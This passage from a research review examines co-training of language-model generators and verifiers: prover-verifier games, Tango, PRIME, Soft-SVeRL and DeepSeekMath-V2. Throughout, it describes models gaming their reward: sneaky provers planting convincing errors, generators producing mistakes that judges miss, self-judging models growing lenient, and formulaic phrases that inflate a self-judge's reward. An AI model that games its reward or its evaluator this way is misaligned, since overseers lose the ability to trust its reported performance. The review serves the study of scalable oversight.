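The researchers also tested whether solutions that a small verifier can check are easier for people to check. They showed contractors solutions from the helpful prover at the end of each round, from the untrained prover, and from two checkpoints of a model trained only for correct answers. For each problem and model, they included at most one correct and one wrong solution. They assigned the solutions at random to 75 contractors, who had 45 seconds for each, worked for at most four hours, and never learned whether they had judged correctly. They collected 15,983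 judgments and excluded four contractors whose results were indistinguishable from guessing.

Training only for correctness made solutions harder to judge. They grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. OpenAI reports that people made nearly twice as many errors on these heavily optimized solutions as on less optimized ones. People judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and faster from round to round, and by the end they were as accurate as they had been on the untrained model's solutions.

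People can also act as the separate verifier described earlier. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* reports that people caught fewer sneaky solutions in later rounds, which suggests that the errors became harder to spot in general and did not only exploit quirks of the small verifier. But the result comes from a pilot study with ten contractors, who had a minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over a month. Practice should have improved their performance, but fatigue could also explain the decline. The main study did not include sneaky solutions.

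### Conditions and costs

The experiment favored the verifier in several ways. Every training problem had a gold answer, which determined both the verifier's labels and the prover's rewards. The only dataset was relatively easy. The researchers also chose how much data to take from earlier rounds partly by checking whether the robustness of a verifier a thousandth the size of the prover increased from round to round. The main result for that size therefore shows that a verifier can keep up under suitable settings, but not how often it would without that tuning.

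The verifier's size relative to the prover's also matters. The dynamics were similar for verifiers between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's size. At a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were barely readable. At equal size, the prover performed well, but its solutions were hard to read and the verifier did not become more robust. The researchers can't rule out that poor settings caused the results at either extreme. They also suggest that a very small verifier may be unable to check the solutions at all, and that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself.

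The form of the reward also mattered. With the correctness-first reward, the number of steps the sneaky prover needed fell between rounds 1 and 3 and rose again only from round 5. Throughout that training, a very small classifier could easily tell helpful solutions from sneaky ones. The verifier could therefore lower its loss by recognizing each prover's style, the kind of cue Anil and colleagues warned about. In the main runs, the same classifier was almost perfect at the end of the first round but close to chance in the last, so later verifiers had to rely on something other than style.

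Training the helpful prover to write readable solutions also limited its accuracy gain to about half of that from training on correctness alone, a loss the researchers call a legibility tax. Part of this loss may come from using the same text as both the model's working and its explanation.

### The decoupled game

In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) put the accuracy in the original experiment at 60%, compared with 80% for training on correctness alone. Their method separates finding the correct answer from writing a solution that is easy to check. A solver first trains only for correct answers and then stays fixed. A translator then rewrites its solutions in one of two roles. The faithful translator has to keep the solver's answer and make the solution easy to check. The sneaky translator sees the correct answer and writes a convincing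 solution that reaches a different answer.

The solver and translators started from Llama-2-7b-chat and the verifier from the smaller Qwen2-1.5B. Training ran for eight rounds. On test problems, the faithful translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so accuracy hardly changed, from 57.0% for the solver alone to 56.9%. Kim and Lee's reproduction of the ordinary game reached only 22.3%. They note that the ordinary prover had no space to reason before writing its solution, which may account for much of that difference.

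The evidence about the verifier is more limited. The sneaky translator needed more steps to find convincing errors in round 2 than in round 1, but the paper shows these dynamics only for the first two rounds and includes no human study.

One of its examples also raises doubts about how checkable the solutions became. A library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the problem asks for the total. By round 8, the faithful translator computes 42 and 126 and then gives the answer, 168, without showing the addition. The sneaky translator writes almost the same steps and answers 126. The solutions differ only in the final addition, which the faithful one leaves out, so a reader has to do it to tell which answer is right.

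### Games over single steps and claims

*SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a sneaky generator to replace a single correct step in a solution with a wrong one, and a critic to detect the change. To confirm that the altered step is wrong, it has a language model finish the solution several times from each version of the step. The altered step counts as wrong only if the model succeeds at least 75% of the time from the original step and never from the altered one.

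The critic's accuracy rose from 70.8% to 77.7% on ProcessBench and from 71.0% to 75.8% on PRM800K. Both are fixed sets of reasoning steps with human labels, and neither includes the newest sneaky steps. The sneaky generator was also the weaker player from the start, so beating it was not a demanding test of the critic. The imbalance grew after the first round of training, so Chen and colleagues pitted the updated generator against the original critic to produce the next round's data.

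In *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a critic searches each ordinary output for one likely error, such as a false claim in a biography or an input that makes a program fail. There is no sneaky generator. An outside validator then checks whether the error is real. If it is, the critic earns 1 and the generator 0. Otherwise the rewards are reversed.

For biographies, the validator first confirms that the disputed claim appears in the sentence the critic cited, which prevents the critic from winning with an invented error. It then checks the claim against Wikipedia. For programs, it runs the critic's test on the generator's program and a reference solution, then compares the results. Another language model wrote the reference solutions, and the researchers kept those that passed the dataset's original tests. A reference solution can still be wrong on inputs those tests didn't cover.

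Wu and colleagues compared a critic that trained along with the generator to one that stayed frozen. In the programming runs, the share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, and its tests became minor variations on earlier ones. The trained critic's share stayed above 39%. Because this share also counts tests of correct programs, it is not a catch rate and can fall simply because the generator improves. But the generator facing the trained critic scored slightly higher on HumanEval (93.3% compared with 92.1%, a difference of only two of the 164 problems), so a shortage of errors is unlikely to explain the frozen critic's decline.

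In the biography runs, about 81% of the frozen critic's objections eventually turned out to be groundless, compared with about 60% of the trained critic's. Yet the share of correct claims was slightly higher with the frozen critic, at 82.5% compared with 81.7%. The generator facing the frozen critic had learned to evade it by making fewer claims, which the share of correct claims alone doesn't show. It averaged 17.8 correct and 3.8 wrong claims per biography, compared with 21.6 and 4.8 for the generator facing the trained critic and 19.6 and 12.1 for the untrained generator.

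A critic can also lower accuracy early in training. In a run with a larger model, the share of correct claims fell from 65.3% to 64.1% because the critic raised minor or mistaken objections, then rose to 88.9%. The gains also depend on the validator. When Wu and colleagues replaced its judgments with random ones, the share ended at 60.7%, below the untrained model's 61.9%. They used the same fact-checking procedure to train and evaluate the biography models, so neither training nor evaluation would catch a false claim that the procedure accepts.

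## Tango and PRIME: verifiers retrained on answer keys

Tango and PRIME train the verifier on solutions that the generator writes during ordinary training, labeled using the answer key. Unlike prover–verifier games, they have no sneaky prover. This setup should give retraining its best chance of preserving the verifier's advantage, because the verifier keeps training on the generator's current errors with gold labels.

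### One cycle of Tango

*RL Tango* starts from two models of about seven billion parameters each. The generator, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, is specialized for mathematics and the verifier, Qwen2.5-7B, is not, so the verifier starts out weaker at math. *RL Tango* first trains the generator to divide its solutions into marked steps. It also trains the verifier separately for 40 training steps, so that it learns the output format and reaches a reasonable accuracy. After that, it updates the verifier once for every three generator updates.

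For a generator update, the generator writes five solutions to each problem. The verifier comments on every step of a solution, marks the step correct or incorrect, and ends with a verdict on the whole solution. The generator's reward has two parts. The final answer receives 1 if it matches the answer key and 0 otherwise, and each step receives +1/*K* if the verifier marks it correct and −1/*K* if not, where *K* is the number of steps. Dividing by *K* keeps the generator from increasing its reward just by adding steps.

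Suppose the generator works through the divisibility problem in three steps. It counts 25 multiples of 4, counts 16 multiples of 6, and adds them to get 41. The answer key gives a reward of 0. A verifier that detects the missed overlap gives +1/3, +1/3 and −1/3, which penalizes the generator for the faulty step. A verifier that doesn't detect it gives +1/3 three times, the same total that a flawless solution earns.

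Tango normalizes the two parts separately and adds them with weights 1 − α and α. With GRPO, Tango decays α from 0.1 to 0.001 to reduce the risk of reward hacking late in training. The step part of each token's reward is the sum of the marks for its own step and all later ones, so in a long solution it can have more influence than the initial α of 0.1 suggests. At 0.001 the verifier has almost no influence. The generator therefore has the least reason to exploit the verifier when it is most able to, which makes Tango an easier test for a verifier than a run in which the verdicts supply the whole reward.

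For a verifier update, the generator writes one new solution to each problem, and the verifier judges it five times. Each judgment earns 1 if its final verdict matches the answer key, plus up to 0.8 for following the format. The step marks have no labels, so they improve only if checking the steps properly helps the verifier reach the right verdict. The generator's reward uses the step marks and not the final verdict, but the answer key directly trains only the final verdict.

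### The collapse to "always incorrect"

Early in training, most of the generator's solutions are wrong, so most of the verifier's training labels are "incorrect". With ordinary GRPO, the verifier soon rejected everything. If 80% of solutions are wrong, a verifier that rejects everything is right 80% of the time and catches every error, but its Youden's J is zero.

*RL Tango* describes this state as locally stable. This may be because GRPO learns from differences in reward between judgments of the same solution, and when the verifier judges a solution "incorrect" all five times, every judgment earns the same reward for its verdict.

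To reduce the imbalance, the researchers scale each update by a factor inversely proportional to the square root of the number of solutions of the same kind (correct or wrong), averaged over recent batches. When 20% of solutions are correct, each correct one counts twice as much as a wrong one. Together, the correct solutions then have half the weight of the wrong ones, up from a quarter without the scaling.

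The same factor should help later in training, when the imbalance reverses. At 80% accuracy, it doubles the weight of each wrong solution. The researchers discuss only the early imbalance, but the later one is a bigger threat to the verification advantage because the verifier's easy shortcut is then to accept wrong solutions. Gold labels alone don't prevent either collapse, and with majority-vote labels the verifier can also collapse because the labels become wrong.

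### What the Tango runs measured

| Measurement | Solutions judged by the verifier | Source of labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator accuracy on MATH 500 | None, since this tests only the generator | Answer key | 66.6% before reinforcement learning, 81.4% after 200 generator updates |
| Verifier's outcome F1 during training | Fresh, from the current generator | Answer key | Rose steadily |
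| ProcessBench score of the final verifier | A fixed set, not from this generator | Annotated step errors | 43.9 on average |
| Step and outcome F1 on a letter task | Fresh, on unseen problems | Exact labels for every step | Both rose |

On MATH 500, a set of competition problems, GRPO with only the answer key reached 74.6% after 200 generator updates, and Tango matched that after 60. Tango gave similar gains with two other reinforcement learning algorithms. The step marks therefore seem to help the generator, but these scores can't show whether the verifier was still reliable at the end, when its marks hardly counted. Some of the larger relative gains also rest on very few problems. On AIME 2025, which has 30 problems, accuracy doubled from 10% to 20%, or three more problems solved.

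On ProcessBench, the final Tango verifier scored 43.9, compared with 32.6 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a close relative of the model it started from. It did best on grade-school problems (53.1) and worst on the olympiad-level problems of Omni-MATH (36.3). Tango reports this score only for the final verifier and on a fixed set. The result suggests that training improved step checking in general, but it doesn't show whether the verifier kept up with its own generator.

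The F1 curve is the closest thing to an audit on fresh outputs. It was computed on training data, but the run draws fewer than 80,000 problems from a pool of 455,000, so most of them were probably new to the verifier when it judged the solutions. The use of F1 as the metric is a bigger problem.

### Why a rising F1 can mislead

F1 is normally the harmonic mean of precision and recall. If correct solutions are the positive class, precision is the accuracy among accepted outputs, and recall is the correct-acceptance rate (TPR). In terms of the generator's accuracy *p*, this gives

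F1 = 2 × TPR × *p* / (acceptance rate + *p*)

A verifier that accepts everything has a TPR and an acceptance rate of 1, so its F1 is 2*p* / (1 + *p*), where *p* is the generator's accuracy. As *p* rises from 0.50 to 0.80, F1 rises from 0.67 to 0.89 with no change in the verifier.

ProcessBench uses the name F1 for a different quantity, the harmonic mean of the verifier's accuracy on solutions that contain an error and its accuracy on correct ones. For whole-solution verdicts, these are the catch rate and the correct-acceptance rate. The earlier two-round example, in which the catch rate halves from 0.80 to 0.40, shows how far apart the two definitions can be:

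| | Round 0 (*p* = 0.50) | Round 3 (*p* = 0.80) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard F1 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Standard F1 of a verifier that accepts everything | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Harmonic mean of correct-acceptance rate and catch rate | 0.85 | 0.56 |

Standard F1 rises even though the verifier has become much worse at catching errors. By round 3, the verifier barely outperforms one that accepts everything.

*RL Tango* defines F1 for its ProcessBench scores but does not define the "outcome F1" in its training curve. If the curve uses the ProcessBench definition, its rise is good evidence that the verifier improved on fresh outputs, but a verifier that began by rejecting nearly everything could also raise its score by accepting more correct solutions while catching a smaller share of errors. If the curve uses the standard definition, part of the rise comes from the generator's growing accuracy, and the share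 of errors the verifier catches could have fallen.

Under either definition, a verifier that rejects everything scores zero, so the rising curve confirms that the reweighting prevented the early collapse. It doesn't show whether the verifier caught as large a share of errors at the end as at the beginning. Separate curves for the correct-acceptance rate and the catch rate would have shown this, and the training data contained everything needed to plot them.

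### A task with gold labels for every step

The researchers also trained a smaller generator and verifier, both starting from Qwen2.5-1.5B, to take the last letter of each word in a list and join the letters together. Each step handles one word, so a program can label every step. Training lists had up to 10 words and test lists up to 12. They ran the full method, GRPO without a verifier, a version with a frozen generator, and a version with a frozen verifier.

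When both models were trained, the verifier's F1 rose for individual steps as well as for whole solutions, although it was rewarded only for its verdicts on whole solutions. When the generator was frozen, the verifier improved at first and then leveled off. *RL Tango* takes this difference as a sign that the verifier needs the varied solutions of an improving generator. That may be right, but if the curves show standard F1, the generator's rising accuracy also raises the co-trained verifier's score, an effect that is absent when the generator is frozen.

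The run with the frozen verifier comes close to testing an old verifier on fresh outputs. The verifier's F1 shifted only slightly as the generator changed, so retraining probably had little lost accuracy to restore on this simple task. But the verifier was inaccurate from the start, and it still harmed the generator, which made no progress for 20 steps and finished below the generator trained without a verifier, even though its reward included the answer key throughout.

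### PRIME: the same verifier, updated or fixed

PRIME offers a more direct test of whether retraining preserves accuracy. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, used a process reward model, which scores the individual steps or tokens of a solution. Theirs needs no labels for the steps. It is itself a language model, and its score for each token is

β × log(probability under the reward model / probability under a frozen reference model)

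with β set to 0.05. The token scores add up to a score for the whole solution, and training raises this total for solutions that are correct by the answer key and lowers it for wrong ones. Suppose a solution has 300 tokens, and the reward model gives each of them 1.1 times the probability that the reference model does. The total is 0.05 × 300 × log 1.1 = 1.43, which the logistic function used in training converts to an 81% chance that the solution is correct.

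In each round, the generator writes four solutions to each of 256 mathematics or programming problems. The researchers grade the solutions with an answer key or test cases and keep only the problems that are moderately difficult for the generator. The reward model trains on the graded solutions, and the generator's reward combines the token scores with the grade. The grade keeps the token scores from completely misleading the generator, but these scores don't fade out as they do in Tango.

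Cui and colleagues compared three runs. In the first, they started the reward model from the generator's initial weights and updated it in every round. In the second, they started from EurusPRM, a reward model they had already trained on 500,000 additional examples generated by other models, and also kept updating it. In the third, they used EurusPRM without updating it further.

They measured accuracy by pairing correct and wrong solutions from the current generator and testing whether the reward model's score for the whole solution distinguished them. Guessing gives 50% on such pairs however good the generator is, so the generator's progress can't inflate this measure as it does standard F1. If the test was whether the correct solution got the higher score, this accuracy is one minus the selection error that Arunkumar and colleagues used.

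The fixed EurusPRM started with high accuracy, which fell gradually over about 200 steps. Both updated models became more accurate over the same period. Cui and colleagues plot the curves on an axis from 50% to 75% and give no figures for individual points, so the direction of the change is clearer than its size. The generator earned higher training reward and did better on test problems with the updated EurusPRM than with the fixed one.

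EurusPRM's rising curve is the more informative of the two. The other reward model began identical to the reference model, so it initially gave every token a score of zero and could only improve. EurusPRM started with an advantage, and its accuracy fell when it was held fixed but rose when it was updated. This is direct evidence that retraining on fresh outputs with gold labels can preserve a verifier's accuracy, at least for 200 steps.

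### How far the comparison reaches

Each run trained its own generator, so the three reward models judged different solutions. The generator paired with the fixed model was trained to get higher scores from that model, so it may have learned to make errors the model accepts. Its errors may also have been harder to detect in general. Having the fixed model score solutions from the updated run would help separate these explanations, because that run's generator never trained on the fixed model's scores.

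The paper is also inconsistent about whether the reward model scores new solutions before or after training on them. The algorithm listing puts scoring first, but the text puts the update first. If the researchers computed accuracy after the update, the updated models had just trained on the labels for the solutions in the test, and their accuracy curves would be too high. The fixed model's decline doesn't depend on the order.

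The decline may be steeper for this kind of reward model than for others. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) cites work by Lin and colleagues in which implicit rewards learned from preference data generalized worse to new kinds of outputs than rewards from an explicit scoring layer, possibly because they rely more on superficial features of individual tokens. A frozen verifier that reasons in writing might lose accuracy more slowly than EurusPRM did.

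The generator did best with the reward model that started from the generator's own initial weights. It did less well with EurusPRM, which had already been trained on other models' solutions, even when EurusPRM was updated during the generator's training. Cui and colleagues conjecture that the first reward model worked better because it trained only on solutions from the generator it had to judge.

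Retraining the reward model slows training steps moderately. A step took 28% longer with PRIME than with the answer key alone (680 seconds versus 531), and almost all of the extra time went into updating the reward model. However, PRIME needed only 40% as many steps to reach the same training reward. In a longer run of 800 steps, its generator stayed ahead of the one trained on the answer key alone, but the accuracy curves for the reward models stop at about step 200, so it's unclear whether retraining kept working after that.

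The Tango researchers reproduced PRIME and found that Tango's generator did better on all the benchmarks after 200 training steps. They argue that a verifier that samples written judgments is harder to exploit than one that computes a fixed score. The benchmark results don't test this claim, since they measure only the generators. Sampling also adds noise without removing bias. If a verifier accepts a certain kind of wrong step 70% of the time, a generator that produces such steps is still rewarded on average.

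### Taking the verifier out of the reward, or freezing it

*Putting the Value Back in RL* (Sareen, Moss and colleagues, 2025) trains one model both to solve problems and to judge solutions, a method called RL<sup>V</sup>. The reward for solving depends only on the answer key. The model also learns from the same graded solutions to answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether a solution is correct. Half of these examples are correct and half are wrong, which addresses the imbalance that made Tango's verifier collapse.

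The judgments never feed into the reward, so the model can't raise its reward by judging more leniently. The model uses them only after training, when it writes many solutions and weights each one's vote by its own probability of answering "Yes". With 512 solutions per problem, accuracy on MATH 500 was about 4% higher than when the same procedure used a model trained only to solve problems and then prompted to judge. Sareen and colleagues show that training on fresh, graded solutions produces a more useful judge. The result is weaker evidence about co-training in which the verifier supplies rewards, because nothing in their training pushed the generator toward errors that the judge accepts.

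*Self-Trained Verification* (2026) trains the verifier first, then freezes it while the generator learns. The verifier's accuracy when it is frozen is therefore measured on the generator's earlier outputs, and PRIME's fixed reward model is a reason to measure it again as the generator changes.

### What the answer key leaves unaudited

When a training run has an answer key, developers could log both of the verifier's error rates on final answers in every cycle without labeling anything. In Tango, three generator updates produce 3,840 solutions if each batch contains 256 problems. Each solution comes with a grade from the answer key and a verdict that the verifier gave before its next update. If 80% of the solutions are correct, about 770 are wrong. That is enough to measure a catch rate of 0.40 to within about 3.5 points if the solutions were independent. The actual estimate would be somewhat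 less precise because each problem has five solutions.

The audit doesn't cover the steps, although the verifier contributes to the generator's reward through its scores for steps or tokens in both Tango and PRIME. Training on an answer key can even lead the verifier to misjudge steps. In the earlier example, where a solution reaches the correct answer of 33 despite two miscounts, a Tango verifier is rewarded if it overlooks the miscounts but not if it rejects the solution because of them.

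A verifier can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. In one of the sample verifications in *RL Tango*, the problem asks how many integers *n* make an expression with a square root a real number. The correct answer is 901, and the generator answers 1,000. The verifier rejects the solution, which would earn it the full reward for correctness. But its own count is 899, because it leaves out *n* = 1 and *n* = 100, for which the quantity under the root is zero.

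The results on the letter task don't rule out that such mistakes are common in mathematics. In the letter task, a wrong letter in any step normally makes the final answer wrong too, so labels for whole solutions carry a lot of information about the steps. In mathematics, errors can cancel out or have no effect on the answer. Tango acknowledges that the accuracy of the step marks couldn't be tracked during mathematics training because the dataset has no step labels.

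## Soft-SVeRL: one model that grows lenient toward itself

Tango and PRIME give the verifier its own weights and train it using known correct answers. In Soft-SVeRL, which the AI company Cohere published in May 2026, one model writes answers and judges them, so each update changes both roles. Gold labels make up only part of the judge's training data. Dash and colleagues chose a task where fixed rules can measure true performance separately from the model's own reward.

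### The task and its two scores

The model, Command R7B, has about seven billion parameters and has to follow instructions with several explicit requirements. Before training, a stronger model, DeepSeek R1, turned each of about 56,000 prompts into a checklist, usually of five to eight yes-or-no questions. One example prompt asks for two mystery books in a numbered list, with an author and a reason for each, and the closing line "Happy reading!" A response that leaves out the authors meets four of the five requirements and earns 0.8. If the model wrongly marks the author requirement as met when it judges this response, the reward rises to 1.0 even though the response is no better.

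The paper's algorithm also multiplies the credit for incomplete responses by a factor β. If β were 0.5, the same wrong verdict would raise the reward from 0.4 to 1.0. A smaller β gives incomplete responses less credit, but it also increases the reward gained when a final wrong "yes" makes a response count as complete.

The true score comes from IFEval, 541 prompts whose requirements fall into 25 types, such as length limits and required keywords. A program checks each requirement, so its verdicts can't become more lenient during training. But these gold labels are narrow. If a prompt asks for two science fiction books, the rules may accept *1984*, while a language model may reject it as political fiction. The reward also depends on the checklist, so it can be wrong even when every verdict is right, for instance if DeepSeek R1 left out a requirement.

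### Two ways to earn a higher reward

Dash and colleagues trace always-yes collapse to the two causes described earlier, shared blind spots and shared gradients. In the book example, a model that omits the authors because it misread the request may misread it again when it judges the response. Because both roles use the same weights, an update can raise the reward by improving the answers or by making the verdicts more lenient.

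GRPO normally treats each score as a fixed number, so it doesn't directly push the model toward leniency. Verdicts can still become more lenient as a side effect of weight updates, or directly if training also reinforces the "yes" votes. The paper says the run without safeguards optimized both roles jointly on the verifier's reward, but doesn't measure how much of the rise in reward came from more lenient verdicts.

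Another of its experiments helps separate the causes by using a frozen copy of the initial model as the judge. This copy has the same blind spots as the generator but can't grow more lenient. After 200 steps, the generator scored 73.83% on IFEval, almost the same as at the start (73.89%). Blind spots were apparently enough to make the judge useless, but the large decline occurred only with shared weights. However, the frozen-judge run was half as long, so it may have missed a later decline.

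A judge's blind spots can also do serious damage when the judge stays fixed. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026; not the Zhou of *Variation in Verification*) trained the model Qwen3-4B to prefer math answers that it had itself accepted. An output format that suppressed reasoning kept the model's accuracy low. The acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed near 20%.

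To see whether the answers had changed, Zhou had the original, frozen judge score wrong answers from before and after training. The judge's false acceptance rate rose from 65% to 89%, so the wrong answers had become more convincing to it. The rate also rose for judges from other model families, from 76% to 92% for Gemma-3-12B and from 48% to 57% for Llama-3.1-8B. The generator was producing errors that several judges miss. This is a different failure from the growing leniency that Dash and colleagues describe, although both raise the acceptance rate.

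### The run without safeguards

When Command R7B trained on its own verdicts with no safeguards, its IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps while its reward rose. This is the clearest gap between reported and true performance among the co-training runs covered so far, because the two moved in opposite directions and the rules that measured true performance were not used in training.

The size of the gap is less clear because Dash and colleagues don't report values for the reward. The reward also gives partial credit and comes from training prompts rather than IFEval. If it were on the same scale as the IFEval score, the gap would have widened by more than 18.8 points.

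Reported accuracy can exceed true accuracy by at most the share of wrong answers, because the acceptance rate can't exceed 100%. Zhou tested this limit in several settings, and it hardly moved in those runs because accuracy stayed flat. In the Cohere run, the limit rose as the model got worse. For whole-response verdicts on IFEval, it would have been 26 points at the start and 45 points at step 400.

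A complete collapse can't by itself explain why accuracy kept falling, because GRPO gets no learning signal when all answers to a prompt earn the same reward. The damage probably came earlier or from the few rejections that remained.

GRPO gives rare rejections a lot of weight. Dash and colleagues sampled eight answers per prompt. If seven get full reward and one gets less, standard normalization gives the seven about +0.38 each and the other −2.65, whether it scored 0 or 0.8. If such rejections fall on good answers as often as bad ones, the updates are mostly noise. If they fall on good answers more often, Youden's J is negative and training favors the bad ones. The paper doesn't report how often these rejections fell on good or bad answers.

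### What the safeguards can and can't catch

Besides using the gold examples, replayed fresh outputs and repeated votes described earlier, Soft-SVeRL penalizes "yes" votes on responses that failed at least one requirement.

If the response with the missing authors passes the other four requirements, and each requirement gets three votes, the paper's thresholds would treat the response as follows.

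| "Yes" votes on the authors | Verdict on the authors | Label added to the replay data | Penalty on these votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fail | "No" | None |
| 1 | Fail | "No" | Yes |
| 2 | Fail | None | Yes |
| 3 | Pass | "Yes", which is wrong | None |

The last row matters for collapse because the penalty also misses the unanimous error. If the votes are independent and each has a 30% chance of accepting the missing authors, about 97% of the labels that replay adds for this error would be right. If that chance grows to 90%, only about 4% would be right. Replay can therefore strengthen good judging early on and reinforce leniency later. Only the gold examples provide a training signal that stays independent of the model's current verdicts.

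The penalty can also discourage correct votes. The paper says the penalty targets requirements with mixed votes, but the condition in its algorithm also includes requirements that received unanimous approval, as long as the response failed another requirement. So if a response leaves out the authors, the penalty can apply to correct "yes" votes on the numbered list and the closing phrase.

### The four stabilized runs

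Dash and colleagues trained four versions with safeguards for 100 steps each. All four used gold examples.

| Replayed fresh outputs | Votes per requirement | Penalty weight | IFEval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 73.89% |
| No | 3 | 0.5 | 74.77% |
| No | 3 | 0.1 | 75.56% |
| Yes | 3 | Probably 0.1 | 76.27% |
| Yes | 8 | 0.1 | 77.02% |

Reducing the penalty added 0.79 points. The researchers suggest that the heavier penalty had suppressed positive verdicts the generator needed, which fits the penalty's effect on correct votes.

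Replay then added 0.71 points on IFEval. This result is the most directly relevant to fresh outputs, and it is consistent with the idea that a verifier needs to train on them as well as on trustworthy labels. But IFEval measures the generator, and the ablation doesn't test whether replay improved the verifier's verdicts.

Going from three votes to eight added another 0.75 points. The extra votes reduce noise, but they also change what counts as a pass, because the 75% threshold requires all three votes out of three but only six out of eight. If the verifier accepts a met requirement 90% of the time, the requirement passes 73% of the time with three votes and 96% with eight. A response that meets five such requirements would pass all five 21% of the time with three votes and 82% with eight. The same arithmetic applies to an unmet requirement that the verifier accepts 90% of the time, so extra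 votes also let more of its consistent errors through.

Each of these steps is small. On 541 prompts, 0.7 points is about four prompts. If two models got different results on a tenth of the prompts, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 2.7 points in either direction (a 95% range). The total gain of 3.1 points is just outside that range, while the individual steps are well inside it. Averaging several answers per prompt would narrow the range, but the researchers reported the best run from several learning rates for each setting, which can exaggerate small gains.

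The ablation also had no run that used replay without gold examples, so the results can't show whether the model's own labels would be enough. No run used gold examples without the penalty either.

### Compared with outside verifiers

The generator improved much more when a separate, frozen model judged its answers. The runs scored below all started from the same model, and the frozen language-model verifiers used the same DeepSeek R1 checklists.

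| Source of the reward | Steps | IFEval score |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself, no safeguards | 400 | 55.1% |
| The model itself, best safeguards | 100 | 77.0% |
| Frozen copy of the initial model | 200 | 73.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 200 | 82.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 500 | 84.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 200 | 84.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 500 | 85.0% |
| Exact rules | 500 | 88.9% |

Dash and colleagues caution that the 100-step and 500-step gains are not directly comparable. The 200-step results allow a slightly closer comparison. By step 200, the run with GPT-OSS-20B had gained 8.5 of its eventual 10.3 points, so most of the benefit from outside verifiers seems to come early. The best self-judging run gained 3.1 points in 100 steps. With more training, it might have kept improving, leveled off or collapsed.

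### No error rates for the changing verifier

The paper estimates error rates for the two outside verifiers, but only on answers from the initial model.

| Verifier and what it judged | Correct-acceptance rate | Catch rate | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, single requirements | 87% | 72% | 0.59 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, single requirements | 86% | 71% | 0.57 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, whole responses | 48% | 66% | 0.14 |
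| GPT-OSS-120B, whole responses | 55% | 71% | 0.26 |

These figures show that a verifier can miss more than a quarter of unmet requirements and still help the generator considerably. They don't show how many it missed after 500 steps. They also predict the outcome of training only roughly, because the smaller verifier has a slightly higher J on single requirements, but the larger one produced the better generator.

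The paper and its appendices report no error rates for the model that judges itself, either at the start or later. The decline in IFEval and the rise in reward are strong indirect evidence of leniency, but they don't show how far the catch rate fell or whether the safeguards kept it up.

The researchers could have measured this without human annotators. Every requirement in the training prompts is of a type the IFEval rules can check, so a program could have labeled each answer as the model generated it. Even a 100-step run with a batch size of 256 produces at least 25,600 answers. Comparing the program's label for each whole response with the model's own verdict would give the correct-acceptance rate and catch rate throughout training.

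*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) demonstrates this kind of measurement on a different task. The generator, Qwen3-1.7B, trained on a judge's probability that its answer was correct, and the researchers labeled all 25,600 answers in each run with an answer key that the judge never saw. The average reward never exceeded the generator's true accuracy. The judge's probabilities differed from the actual share of correct answers by 7.4 percentage points on average, compared with 14.1 for a more conventional judge built on the same model. These averages cover whole runs and could hide a decline late in training, but the same labels could be used to calculate separate figures for each step.

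### Whether 100 steps are enough

The stabilized runs ended at step 100, while the collapse was recorded over 400 steps. If the unstabilized score fell at a constant rate, it would have been about 69% at step 100, and the best safeguards would have kept the score eight points higher. If the decline began later, an unstabilized model might still have scored well at step 100. The score at step 400 is consistent with either possibility, so a fair comparison requires scores from the same step.

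A late collapse is a realistic possibility. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on grade-school math with the model's current weights as its judge. The reward was the log-probability the judge assigned to "Yes" when asked whether the answer was correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to more than 90%, close to that of a run that used the answer key throughout training, so a developer who stopped there would have concluded that self-judging worked.

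When Rentschler and Roberts kept training, accuracy fell sharply while the reward went on rising. The solutions became formulaic and included phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Averaging the verdicts of four models made the reward smoother but didn't prevent the collapse. Their task and reward differ from Cohere's, so we can't assume the same timing there. But the run shows that a period of real improvement is weak evidence that a self-judge will stay reliable.

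Their remedy gives some reason for optimism about Soft-SVeRL. When they showed the judge the true answer for 10% of the prompts, accuracy stayed stable in extended training, and with 1% it declined only slightly. A small supply of gold labels might be enough to keep training with a self-judge stable. However, Soft-SVeRL trains the verifier on its gold examples instead of showing it the answers, and Dash and colleagues leave tests over longer training to future work.

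## DeepSeekMath-V2: proofs whose labels come increasingly from the verifier

A program can check whether a response meets a length limit, as in Soft-SVeRL, but not whether a proof written in ordinary language is valid. An answer key isn't enough either, because many proof problems have no final answer, and a flawed argument can still reach a correct one. Gold labels for proofs therefore have to come from mathematicians, who are slow, expensive and don't always agree. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, had two experts grade 48 solutions to olympiad problems from 0 to 7. The experts gave the same grade 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 85% of the time. None of the 20 language models in the study matched the experts' grades as closely as the experts matched each other's.

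Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe a system from the AI company DeepSeek that used expert labels at first but no longer did by the end. They propose using more and more computation for verification so that the verifier can label the proofs it will train on next.

### From expert scores to a verifier

The researchers collected 17,503 problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics, and had a general reasoning model write and repeatedly revise proofs. Experts scored a random sample of the proofs, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with minor errors or omissions, and 0 to a proof with a fatal error or critical gap.

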